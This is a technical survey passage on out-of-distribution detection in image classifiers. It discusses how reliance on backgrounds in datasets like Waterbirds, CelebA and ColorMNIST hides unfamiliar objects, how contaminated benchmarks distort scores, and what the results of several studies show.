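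Even among ordinary benchmarks, results depend heavily on which unfamiliar images are used. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a ResNet-18 to sort photographs of apple leaves into four diseases and healthy leaves, with a balanced accuracy of 93.4%. The MSP had an AUROC of 77.5% against images of textures, 48.2% against cars and 41.5% against flowers. Shah chose cars as the easiest case because they look nothing like plants. At the 95% threshold, the detector accepted every car and every flower, a failure that testing only on textures would have missed.

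Results can also vary widely between the classes within a set. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that their best combination of network and score, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals and 84% of donuts as familiar. Classifiers often took the fur seals for sea lions, and they confused the donuts with bagels. The paper recommends publishing the result for every OOD class, so that readers can look up the kinds of input they expect.

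Results also vary by chance, and the limited number of test images usually contributes least to this variation. Rozumnyi and colleagues show that the standard error of FPR95 from sampling n OOD images is at most 1/(2√n), which is under 2 percentage points for 655 images. Repeated training runs differ by much more. Ming and colleagues report an FPR95 for shared-background inputs with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 points over four runs. The mean of four such runs has a standard error of about 6 points, and the difference between two such means has a standard error of about 9 points. A gap of 10 points between two detectors, each tested on its own four runs, could therefore easily be due to chance.

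The figure after the "±" sign can be a standard deviation or a standard error. For the AUROC of energy at r = 0.7, Ming and colleagues report 80.98 ± 4.45, using the standard deviation. Zhang and Ranganath quote the same result as 80.98 ± 2.22, using the standard error. Both describe the same four runs, so the smaller figure doesn't mean the result is more precise.

Results on Waterbirds also vary because each study generates its own composite images. Zhang and Ranganath's results differed considerably from those of Ming and colleagues, although both groups used the generation script from Sagawa and colleagues. Zhang and Ranganath then generated the dataset with several random seeds and obtained drastically different AUROCs for the same standard training method. The training methods still ranked in the same order on each version. AUROCs from different generated datasets are therefore hard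 to compare, but methods tested on the same images can still be compared.

### Flaws in the test images

Every metric so far assumes that the images labelled OOD really are OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked this for classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes by inspecting 400 random images from each of the common OOD test sets and counting those that showed an object from one of the classes. The share was 59.5% for a selection from Places, 57.0% for Species (a set of plants, fungi and animals) and 20.2% for ImageNet-O, but only 2.5% for a set of plants from iNaturalist. In some cases the classes overlapped, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In others the picture also contained a known object, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky.

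If a share c of an OOD set is really ID and the detector accepts 95% of that share, the measured value is

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) · true FPR95 + c · 0.95

For the Places selection, a detector that rejected every genuine OOD image would still have a measured FPR95 of about 57%.

The error is also larger for better classifiers. One test photograph shows a flying fox, a bat that is not among the 1,000 classes, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence to pass the threshold, which counted as a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from four test sets, FPR95 fell for both scores they compared, and on every set it fell more for the Mahalanobis distance than for the MSP.

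The usual shared-background images for Waterbirds also come from Places, so they need the same inspection. A lake scene with a duck in the distance is in-distribution for a bird classifier, so the detector should accept it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement, NINCO, from 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked each image by eye. They added 17 sets of simple synthetic images, such as plain black or plain grey ones, and counted a detector as failing a set if it accepted more than 10% of the images. Some detectors that did well on photographs failed these tests completely. For example, a convolutional network with the Mahalanobis distance accepted every all-black image, which a broken camera could easily produce.

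A clean OOD set can still differ from the training data in photographic style as well as in objects. To separate these two differences, Yang and colleagues assembled ImageNet-OOD, a set of 31,807 images from 637 new classes. The images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so they were collected the same way. Yang and colleagues then tested whether detectors could tell these ordinary photographs of unknown objects from sketches of known objects, which counted as ID because the classifier has a correct class for them.

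All nine detectors had an AUROC below 50%, which means they usually gave a sketch of a known object a higher anomaly score than a photograph of an unknown one. The MSP reached 46.4%, energy 39.9%, the Mahalanobis distance 30.7% and the nearest-neighbour score 26.3%. A change in appearance affected the scores more than a new class did, especially for the feature-based detectors. Yang and colleagues also computed scores from five networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing about any distribution, so their AUROC should be 50%. Several detectors nevertheless rated blurred images as anomalous and noisy ones as familiar. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROCs from these networks stayed near 50%.

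With ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID set, the MSP had an AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD, and the best detector had 80.7%. On OpenImage-O, whose images come from a different source, the newer method ASH-B scored 5.5 points higher than the MSP, but on ImageNet-OOD it scored 0.3 points lower. Much of the apparent progress in detecting new objects may therefore be better detection of a change in image source. The same doubt applies to the fully new inputs in Waterbirds studies, since a photograph of a house number differs from the training images in object, background and style at once.

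Yang and colleagues also show that the result depends on how an evaluation treats misclassified ID images. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit does slightly better than the MSP (80.5% versus 79.8%) when every image of a known class counts as ID, but worse (84.1% versus 86.9%) when misclassified images count as anomalies. The two scores rank the unknown objects almost identically. The maximum logit's advantage in the first case comes from higher familiarity scores for misclassified known objects, which are harmful when the goal is to catch errors.

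Later benchmarks address some of these problems. The near OOD sets in *OpenOOD* (2022) differ from the ID data only in their classes, while its far OOD sets also differ visibly in appearance. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a "full-spectrum" test, in which known objects under new conditions count as ID, and reports that this test was a significant challenge for all methods at the time.

Rozumnyi and colleagues object that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD still take their OOD images from outside the 1,000-class dataset, so a detector might exploit leftover differences in appearance. To build Fi-ImageNet-1k, they searched ImageNet's own validation set for labelling errors. Annotators examined 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had assigned to no ImageNet class, and kept 655 that clearly show something outside the 1,000 classes. With EVA02-L, the best FPR95 among the 21 detectors was 65.0% on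 Fi-ImageNet-1k, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. This gap may also arise because the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k had already misled the people who built ImageNet, and over half show a close relative of the class on the original label. None of these benchmarks varies how strongly a class correlates with its background in training, so none can measure the effect of background reliance.

### Scores that reverse

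Reversing the score doesn't in general fix a detector with an AUROC of 30%, even though it would turn the 30% into 70%. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Testing the Test*. They studied a common way to create anomalies from a labelled dataset, which is to hold out one class, fit a detector to the others, and test whether the held-out class gets higher scores. They did this for each of the ten classes of Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet).

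Their detectors used no classifier or labels. They rated each image by its distance to the nearest normal images, by how few random splits isolated it from the rest (Isolation Forest), or by how much sparser its neighbourhood was than those of its neighbours (Local Outlier Factor). Each detector worked on either raw pixels or the codes of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers.

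On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, between 43% and 50% of the combinations of detector and held-out class had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that the detector tended to score the held-out class as more normal than the normal data. For other classes, the same detector had an AUROC well above 50% without reversing the score. Reversing it would raise the AUROC for the first group but lower it for the second, and nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will arrive. Ascárate and colleagues attribute the low AUROCs to overlap between the held-out class and the normal data, which are a mixture of nine varied classes. A held-out class can lie in the dense middle of this mixture while some normal images lie at its edges.

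The diagnostic neighbourhood class leakage measures how much the classes overlap. It is the fraction of an image's k nearest neighbours that belong to a different class, averaged over all images. A value of 0 means every class forms its own cluster. If ten classes of equal size were completely mixed, the value would be about 0.9.

| Dataset and representation | Leakage | AUROC below 50% | AUROC within 5 points of 50% |
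|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% |
| Imagenette, codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% |

Leakage clearly separates Fashion-MNIST from the other two datasets. It does not explain the difference between the two Fashion-MNIST rows, which have almost the same leakage but very different rates of reversal. Six rows from three datasets are also a small basis for a general rule.

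Classifier-based scores can also reverse. Zhang and Ranganath report that when the background correlates strongly with the label, output-based detection of shared-background inputs is sometimes no better than chance, or even worse. An image of an empty lake contains the background cue for "waterbird" and no bird whose features might lower the classifier's confidence, so it could plausibly get a more confident prediction than many images of real birds. A version of the leakage check for this case uses the network's internal features to find each shared-background image's nearest neighbours and measures the share that are ID images. A high share is a sign that feature-based scores will also have difficulty.

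### A test protocol for background reliance

An experiment can show whether reliance on the background weakens a detector only if it varies that reliance and holds everything else fixed. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* tests on Waterbirds at a single correlation strength of about 0.9, so it can compare detectors but cannot show how much of the error the correlation causes. Varying the correlation matters because shared-background inputs can be hard to detect for other reasons. Ming and colleagues found an FPR95 of 60% for these inputs even at r = 0.5. The following procedure combines their design with the precautions above.

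1. Generate training sets of equal size at several values of r, for example 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. Use several generation seeds, and train several networks on each dataset.
2. Set the threshold for each network on ID images held out from training, such that 95% pass. State the proportions of the four groups in this held-out set.
3. Inspect the OOD images and remove any that show a bird.
4. For unknown objects, report AUROC and FPR95 separately for shared-background and fully new inputs, with the standard deviation over runs. Add the precision for a realistic share of OOD inputs.
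5. For known objects on contradicting or new backgrounds, report the share that the detector flags, separately for correctly classified and misclassified images. True labels exist here, so the true-label loss can be reported next to the predicted-label loss.
6. Check whether predictions follow the background, by recording the predicted class of every shared-background image. Ming and colleagues found that their networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Both figures are necessary, because a network that always answered "waterbird" would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second. If the background has no influence on the prediction, the two figures average 50%. If FPR95 rises with r while this average stays near 50%, the cause is probably something other than reliance on the background.

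## Why relying on the background hides unfamiliar objects

In the Waterbirds training set, the bird matches the label in every image, while the background matches it in only 95% of them. A network that learned the most predictive cue would therefore use the bird. Ordinary training often doesn't produce such a network, because cross-entropy produces smaller updates as the loss falls, regardless of which cue lowered it.

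### How training settles on an easy cue

Let the logit margin m be the waterbird logit minus the landbird logit, and let y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. With these two classes, the loss on one image is log(1 + exp(−y·m)). Its slope with respect to y·m is −(1 − p(true label)), so the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong class scales the image's gradient with respect to the weights. That probability is 0.5 for an image with a loss of 0.69 and 0.05 for an image with a loss of 0.05.

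Suppose the network learns to use the background first, and its margin is +3 on water and −3 on land. The 95% of training images whose background matches the bird then have a loss of 0.049 each. The average pull towards using the bird has dropped from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.093, and just over half of that comes from the 5% of images whose background doesn't match the bird.

Birds are probably harder for the network to recognise than the background, because the background fills most of the picture and comes in two broad types, while the birds belong to 200 species. A weak training signal may therefore not be enough to teach the network about birds, even eventually. Trained networks tend to settle on the simplest predictive cue, which researchers call "simplicity bias".

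*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" for the shrinking pull. In its simplified model, every example of a class contains one feature and only some contain another, and the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. This fits Waterbirds if we consider bird features individually, since nearly every waterbird has water behind it but only some have, for example, a pelican's bill.

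*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a related result for features of different strength. It decomposes the training data into features, each with a strength s_j, and writes z_j* for the trained network's response to feature j. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz_2* / d(s_1²) < 0

A stronger feature 1 makes the trained network respond less to feature 2, even though feature 2 itself is unchanged. According to the theorem, this happens when feature 1 is the stronger of the two and they are coupled, which roughly means that they occur in the same training examples. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is approximately linear in its weights.

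The paper also includes a demonstration with points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly to leave a gap of 0.1 between the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make it use the vertical coordinate. As a result, a point can be very improbable under the training distribution and still get a confident prediction, which directly affects detection. According to the paper, starvation can be useful when the dominant feature also holds at test time, since ignoring weaker features prevents some overfitting.

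Waterbirds is a less extreme case than the plane, because the background points to the wrong label for 240 training images, and the loss on these images keeps pushing the network to use other features. But a large network can also fit them one by one. The ResNet-50 trained by Sagawa and colleagues fitted all 240, and its poor worst-group accuracy suggests that it fitted some of them through details that did not carry over to new birds. Once it had fitted them all, the loss on these images no longer pushed it to use other features.

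### A toy model of the losses

The effect on detection shows up in a model with only two numbers per image. Let "object" be +1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for anything unknown, and let "background" be +1 for water, −1 for land and 0 for any other scene. The margin is

m = a · object + b · background

and the predicted-label loss is log(1 + exp(−|m|)). The table compares a classifier that relies mainly on the background (a = 1, b = 3) with one that relies mainly on the object (a = 3, b = 1).

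| Input | Object, background | Loss with a = 1, b = 3 | Loss with a = 3, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: gull over the ocean | +1, +1 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Shared-background: boat on the ocean | 0, +1 | 0.049 | 0.313 |
| New-background: gull on grey | +1, 0 | 0.313 | 0.049 |
| Contradicting: gull in a forest | +1, −1 | 0.127 (wrong class) | 0.127 |
| Fully new: cat indoors | 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

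When both classifiers use the same score and a threshold of 0.1, the background-reliant one accepts the boat and flags the gull on grey, while the object-reliant one does the opposite. The background-reliant detector responds more to new backgrounds than to new objects. Testing only on fully new inputs would not distinguish the two detectors, because the cat gets the maximum loss from both.

The gull in the forest has the same predicted-label loss in both columns. However, its true-label loss is 2.127 for the background-reliant classifier, which labels it a landbird, and 0.127 for the object-reliant one.

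The toy model has no noise, so every ordinary image has a loss of exactly 0.018, and a threshold of 0.03 would detect the boat even with b = 3. In practice, losses on ordinary images vary, and a boat with a loss of 0.049 would not stand out. The model also specifies only the difference between the two logits, so it has no implications for energy or the maximum logit, which also depend on the logits' absolute values.

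The zeros are also idealised. A real network rarely returns equal probabilities for an unfamiliar input, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, because the softmax is a smooth version of a function that picks one class. If an indoor scene looked slightly like water and had a background value of 0.3, the cat's loss would be 0.554 with b = 1 but only 0.341 with b = 3. This drop in loss could be why a stronger correlation in training also makes fully new inputs harder to detect in practice, which the version with exact zeros cannot explain.

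### A theorem about confident predictions without a known object

Ming and colleagues analyse a model that includes noise. The label y is +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise. The object features z_inv follow a normal distribution with mean y·μ_inv and variance σ_inv² in every direction. The background features z_e also follow a normal distribution, with mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e² in every direction. The training data come from several environments, for example photographs from different regions. μ_inv and σ_inv² are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² differ between environments.

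One might hope that a classifier which is optimal in every environment at once has to ignore the background. Ming and colleagues show that it doesn't. If there are no more environments than background dimensions, and the background means are linearly independent, there is always a direction p (a vector of length 1) and a positive number β such that

p·μ_e / σ_e² = β in every environment

A classifier that uses z_inv together with the projected background signal p·z_e then has the same optimal weights in every environment, 2μ_inv/σ_inv² for the object and 2β for the background. This mixture of background features therefore passes the test of stability across environments, just as the shape of a beak does.

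Theorem 1 gives this classifier an unknown object whose features are orthogonal to μ_inv, so that they add nothing to the logits. The probability of class +1 is then

p(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[2β · p·z_e + log(η / (1 − η))]))

Only the background and the class frequencies remain in the formula. To reach a confidence c, the projected background signal has to be

p·z_e = (1 / 2β) · log[c(1 − η) / (η(1 − c))]

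With equally frequent classes and β = 1, 95% confidence requires a signal of ½ log 19, or 1.47, and 99% confidence requires 2.30. At 95% confidence, the predicted-label loss is 0.051, about the same as for the toy model's boat. A classifier that ignored the background would assign each class a probability of 0.5 for every input with an unfamiliar object, which gives the maximum loss.

Orthogonality matters even when an unknown object's features are random and independent of the label. Ming and colleagues remark that the theorem also covers this case, but a classifier with fixed weights still multiplies those features by 2μ_inv/σ_inv², so a boat that happened to resemble one type of bird would raise or lower the logit.

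The theorem proves that shared-background inputs with any confidence below 100% exist, but not that they are common. We can use the same model to estimate how common they are if we assume that the boat's background comes from the distribution of waterbird backgrounds. The projected signal then has mean βσ_e² and standard deviation σ_e. The distribution of the confidence depends only on βσ_e, which also determines how often the background alone predicts the label correctly. The figures below are calculated from these formulas for one environment with equally frequent classes and an object that alone predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

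| Accuracy of the background alone | Shared-background inputs with at least 95% confidence | AUROC of the MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 33% | 90% |
| 95% | 78% | 83% |
| 98% | 90% | 80% |

In this model, confident predictions on shared-background inputs are usual once the background is a good predictor. The AUROC falls much more slowly, because the classifier also uses the object as well as possible and so becomes even more confident on real birds. A classifier that used only the background would treat a boat and a gull on the same water identically, and its AUROC would be 50%. Such a classifier is plausible. Ming and colleagues cite a result that, with equally frequent classes, relying on the background alone gives a lower average loss than relying on the object alone whenever βσ_e exceeds ‖μ_inv‖/σ_inv, meaning that the background separates the classes more cleanly than the object does.

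### Background information in the outputs and the features

Zhang and Ranganath arrive at a similar explanation by comparing shared-background inputs with fully new ones. If the detector does worse on the shared-background inputs, the likely reason is how the classifier uses backgrounds. They propose that the logits f(x) are then nearly a function g of the background z alone:

f(x) ≈ g(z)

If a classifier relies on the background, a boat and a gull on the same water would have nearly equal logits. MSP, energy, maximum logit and every other score computed from the logits would then fail to distinguish them, so switching between scores could not help much.

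Zhang and Ranganath offer this as a hypothesis. The comparison behind it assumes that the unknown objects in both sets are about equally unlike birds. That assumption fails in the usual Waterbirds test, where one set shows empty scenery and another shows house numbers. Ming and colleagues provide more direct support, since the predicted class followed the background for most of the empty scenes they tested. The approximation is still rough, because trained networks classify some minority-group images correctly.

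A feature-based score could in principle still detect the boat, because the internal representation may contain information that the last layer does not use. Zhang and Ranganath argue that background information interferes with these scores too. An unknown object on a familiar background matches the training data in all the features that describe the scene and differs only in those that describe the object.

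Suppose that ten independent features describe the object, and the boat is shifted by two standard deviations in five of them. This adds 20 to its expected squared Mahalanobis distance. For ordinary images the squared distance has a standard deviation of 4.5, so the boat stands out clearly. If we add 90 independent features that describe the background, and the boat's image is ordinary in all of them, the increase is still 20, but the standard deviation rises to 14.1. Many ordinary images then lie further from the mean than the boat does.

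Zhang and Ranganath make the same point in terms of entropy, arguing that a representation that also encodes the background has higher entropy, so the detector has more to model. They note that a perfect estimate of the training density would still find the unknown object if the representation contained the information that distinguishes it. An imperfect estimate can easily miss a difference confined to a few features. Since a network can encode the background whether or not the background predicts the label, this would also explain why they found that feature-based detection depends less on the correlation strength than output-based detection does.

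### The objection to classifier-based detection in general

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of a position paper, that detection from a supervised classifier would be misconceived even without a spurious cue such as the background. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label is right, not whether the input comes from another distribution, and training on known classes gives the network no reason to learn to detect such inputs. A classifier for cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has whatever feature the network uses to tell cats from dogs.

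A classifier's uncertainty about the label is not always a sign that an input is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a classifier should be unsure which label to give them, although they are plainly ID. Li and colleagues found that output-based scores separated such photographs from the unknown objects of ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Pictures of striped textures are OOD, but they got about the same uncertainty as ordinary ImageNet photographs, and detection was close to chance.

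Their simplest example for feature-based scores uses a ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The model classified these well, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, where chance is 50%. Training had not required the model to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats. This failure concerns the animals rather than the background, so a bird classifier that no longer relied on water could still miss some unfamiliar objects on the water.

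More data would not necessarily help either. Some detectors measure how much several plausible versions of the classifier disagree, since disagreement is expected to grow farther from the training data. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited ID data, all versions would converge and the disagreement would vanish, even though OOD inputs would still exist.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both ID and OOD images to see how much error is unavoidable. This "oracle" has information that no real detector has, yet it still made errors on difficult OOD sets. With features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, its error on ImageNet-OOD was still above 5%. They call this error irreducible for any feature-based method, which seems too strong, because a nonlinear detector, or one that used earlier layers, might separate images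 that a linear classifier on the last layer's features cannot. Their evidence for a gap between the oracle and ordinary detectors is stronger. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in the features raised its AUROC by over 10 points on average, but those directions differed between OOD sets, and nobody can choose them without knowing which OOD images will arrive. Background features are one example of this problem with irrelevant features.

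Some bad results simply come from benchmark errors. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes. Correcting the mistake raised an AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper describes this problem as complementary to Li and colleagues' objection. It also reports a similar gap between an oracle and detectors without OOD data.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. Because this limit applies to every method, not only classifiers, it makes more sense to ask for which inputs a classifier's loss is informative, and why, than to ask whether it can detect inputs from any other distribution.

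### What the classifier does encode

*The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) proposes that scores such as the maximum logit work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, rather than the presence of new ones. This explains both the successes and the failures of these scores. An unknown object activates fewer of the features that normally support a class, so the top logit falls. In a network trained on six classes of CIFAR-10, about ten features had an activation above 1 for images of known classes, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

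They also tested whether these features belong to the object or the background. They trained a classifier on eight classes of objects, including birds and boats, then blurred only the object in each test image. Any feature whose activation changed depended at least partly on the object. On 857 images of seven unknown classes, lower activity in features that respond to known objects accounted for nearly all the variation in the maximum logit. In the image with the lowest maximum logit, these features lowered the logit by 6.2 compared with an average ID image, while all other object-dependent features together lowered it by 1.3.

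This is good evidence that class uncertainty can carry information about unfamiliarity, even though it measures something else. However, Dietterich and Guyer did not make the background predict the class. If it does, the hypothesis implies the same failure as in the toy model. A boat on the ocean lacks the familiar bird but has the familiar water, so with a = 1 and b = 3 its margin is only a quarter smaller than an ordinary input's.

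Familiar features on the object itself can also hide that it is unfamiliar. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a "familiarity trap", where the classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. *COSTARR* (2025) argues that relying on familiarity alone also ignores useful information. Training gives some features small weights, which helps to tell the known classes apart but suppresses evidence of novelty. A boat's hull might strongly activate one of these features yet hardly change the logits. The paper's score combines the features before and after the weights are applied, and the paper reports significantly better detection across several architectures.

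In *RangeAD*, Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026) argue that the primary model already encodes much of the information a detector needs about its data. They call detection that uses this information "On-Model AD" (anomaly detection). For each neuron, their method records the range that contains nearly all its activations on clean data. A new input's anomaly score is the number of neurons whose activations fall outside their range. With an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, the method detected astronomical photographs with an AUROC of 91% to 96%, depending on the settings, compared with 68% for the best of three separate detectors.

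These results only partly address the point raised by Li and colleagues. On numerical tables, the method beat almost all its competitors even with an untrained network, so the activations contained useful information about anomalies before the network had learned anything about the classes. Training added to that information. The astronomical photographs are also entirely new inputs, and Hinkamp and colleagues did not test a spurious background. An empty lake would probably be difficult for their score to detect. A neuron that responds to beaks is inactive on many training images because the beak is hidden or has another shape, so its inactivity on the lake would be within the normal range. A boat could still raise the score, but only if it pushed enough neurons beyond the values they reach on birds and scenery.

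## Experiments with unfamiliar objects

If reliance on the background hides unfamiliar objects, a detector should accept more shared-background inputs as the correlation strength r rises. Ming and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network on versions of Waterbirds with r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The detector accepted more of these inputs at the higher values, but the increase was small compared with the noise, and the acceptance rate for fully new inputs rose more.

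### Waterbirds at three correlation strengths

Ming and colleagues used a ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, that had been pretrained on other images. They trained it for 30 passes through the training set, with four runs for each value of r, and used energy as the anomaly score. The table gives FPR95 in per cent with its standard deviation over the four runs, followed by the mean AUROC.

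| OOD images | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-background: land and water scenes | 59.9 ± 12.4 / 88.5 | 74.2 ± 13.1 / 81.0 | 74.4 ± 12.5 / 79.8 |
| Fully new: iSUN scenes | 19.7 ± 10.7 / 91.9 | 43.2 ± 12.5 / 91.8 | 57.4 ± 15.5 / 82.5 |
| Fully new: LSUN scenes | 22.6 ± 12.1 / 90.8 | 43.3 ± 16.7 / 90.1 | 52.7 ± 13.7 / 84.6 |
| Fully new: SVHN house numbers | 15.3 ± 5.1 / 95.7 | 25.5 ± 8.1 / 95.6 | 43.9 ± 23.8 / 93.3 |

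At r = 0.9, the detector accepted about three quarters of the empty land and water scenes. Accuracy on ID images fell only from 96.9% at r = 0.5 to 94.7% at r = 0.9, so someone monitoring only accuracy would hardly have noticed a problem.

Ming and colleagues conclude that a stronger correlation severely worsens detection of both kinds of input. The evidence for this is weak for shared-background inputs on Waterbirds. FPR95 rose by 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, but with four runs at each value, the standard error of that difference is about 9 points. Nearly all of the rise came before r = 0.7. The detector also accepted 60% of the empty scenes at r = 0.5, where the background does not help predict the label, so most of the failure at r = 0.9 was already present without the correlation.

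In the theoretical model, a classifier that ignores the background assigns equal probability to every class when shown an unfamiliar object, which would make detection easy. The result at r = 0.5 suggests that real networks behave very differently, even when the background doesn't help them classify the training images. An empty scene shares most of its content with a training image, and a network might, for example, respond to foliage or waves as if they were plumage.

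The effect of the correlation is clearer for fully new inputs. As r rose, their average FPR95 increased from 19% to 37% and then to 51%. For iSUN alone, the increase was 38 points, about four times its standard error. The gap between the two kinds of input therefore narrowed from 41 points to 23.

Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7, the FPR95 for iSUN more than doubled while the AUROC stayed at about 92%. The overall ranking had not deteriorated, so a minority of ID images had probably moved to high anomaly scores. Accepting 95% of ID images then required a higher threshold, which also let in more unfamiliar images. Birds on contradicting backgrounds are the obvious candidates for this minority. If so, part of the increase in FPR95 comes from a change in the scores of known birds and would occur even if the scores of unfamiliar objects stayed the same.

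### Faces and coloured digits

Ming and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other cues. In one test, the classifier had to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes. Gender served as the cue, because 82.9% of the grey-haired people in the training set were men and 82.9% of the others were women. Bald men served as the shared-background inputs, since they have the cue but no hair to classify. The detector accepted 71.3% of the bald men and an average of 13.9% of the fully new images. Reducing r from about 0.8 to 0.7 lowered the acceptance rate for bald men by 1.1 percentage points, which is within the noise.

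ColorMNIST consists of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and the classifier had to tell 0 from 1. Each digit had two usual background colours, red and purple for 0, and green and pink for 1. In this dataset r is the probability of each usual colour, so 50%, 70% and 90% of the digits were on one of their usual colours when r was 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 respectively. The shared-background inputs were digits other than 0 and 1 on the same four colours.

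| Share on a usual colour | FPR95, other digits on familiar colours | Mean FPR95, textures and scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.4 ± 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 13.5 ± 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 30.5 ± 10.4 | 7.6 |

The digit test is the best evidence in the study that the cue causes the failure. Without a correlation, the detector caught nearly all of the unfamiliar digits, and the 25-point increase is almost five times its standard error. It is also the only one of the three tests that places a new object on a familiar background. The Waterbirds scenes contain no object, and the bald men differ from the training images by lacking hair. But a digit on a flat colour is much simpler than a boat at sea, so the size of the effect may not carry over to photographs.

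### Whether the predictions follow the cue

Ming and colleagues checked which class their Waterbirds networks assigned to the empty scenes, because a high FPR95 does not show why the detector accepted an image. The predicted class matched the scenery for 93.9% of the water scenes and 80.7% of the land scenes. The average was 87%, compared with 50% by chance, so the scenery influenced the predictions.

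The paper gives a single pair of figures and does not state the value of r. Without the same figures for r = 0.5, readers cannot tell how much of this influence comes from the correlation. The predicted class also does not show how confident the network is. A network could classify every lake as a waterbird with a probability of 0.55, and the detector would then flag all of them.

The corresponding check on CelebA is weaker. The networks classified 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, but there is no matching figure for women without hair. A network that classified any bare scalp as grey-haired would give the same result. Bald men also tend to be older, so the networks may have used signs of age.

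### Five scores compared

Ming and colleagues also compared energy with four other scores at high correlation strengths. Each cell gives the FPR95 for shared-background inputs, followed by the average FPR95 for fully new inputs.

| Score | Waterbirds, r = 0.7 | CelebA, r ≈ 0.8 | ColorMNIST, 90% on a usual colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 74.7 / 47.5 | 83.7 / 22.6 | 43.0 / 3.2 |
| ODIN | 77.3 / 34.1 | 81.1 / 11.5 | 38.1 / 1.9 |
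| Energy | 74.2 / 37.4 | 71.3 / 13.9 | 30.5 / 7.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69.4 / 0.8 | 78.8 / 2.3 | 15.0 / 0.04 |
| Gram matrices | 58.3 / 0.7 | 81.2 / 3.1 | 4.3 / 0.05 |

On all three datasets, every score did worse on shared-background inputs than on fully new ones. The two feature-based scores, Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices, missed at most about 3% of the fully new inputs. But on Waterbirds even Gram matrices missed more than half of the empty scenes, and on CelebA they were hardly better than MSP. A benchmark of only fully new inputs would suggest that feature-based scores had nearly solved the problem.

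With two classes, ODIN differs from MSP only in that it alters the input pixels. On Waterbirds, this alteration reduced the FPR95 for fully new inputs by 13 points but did not change it for shared-background inputs. If the classifier already relies on water to identify waterbirds, altering the pixels may raise its confidence as much for an empty lake as for a real bird.

In a plot of the CelebA features, the bald men lie between the clusters of the two classes and partly overlap with them, which explains why they were hard to detect with distance scores. The house numbers form a separate group.

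### A repetition on three datasets

Zhang and Ranganath repeated the experiments with some changes. Their CelebA classifier recognised blond hair instead of grey hair, and their digits themselves were red or green. They kept the training sets the same size at every correlation strength, which rules out the amount of data as an explanation, and they averaged over five runs. For shared-background inputs, the AUROC of all four output-based scores (MSP, ODIN, energy and maximum logit) fell as the correlation rose, in some cases to 50% or lower.

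For the energy score on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, their AUROC of 82.1% is close to the 81.0% that Ming and colleagues found. Other results differed much more between the two studies, partly because the Waterbirds dataset changes with the random seed used to generate it. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

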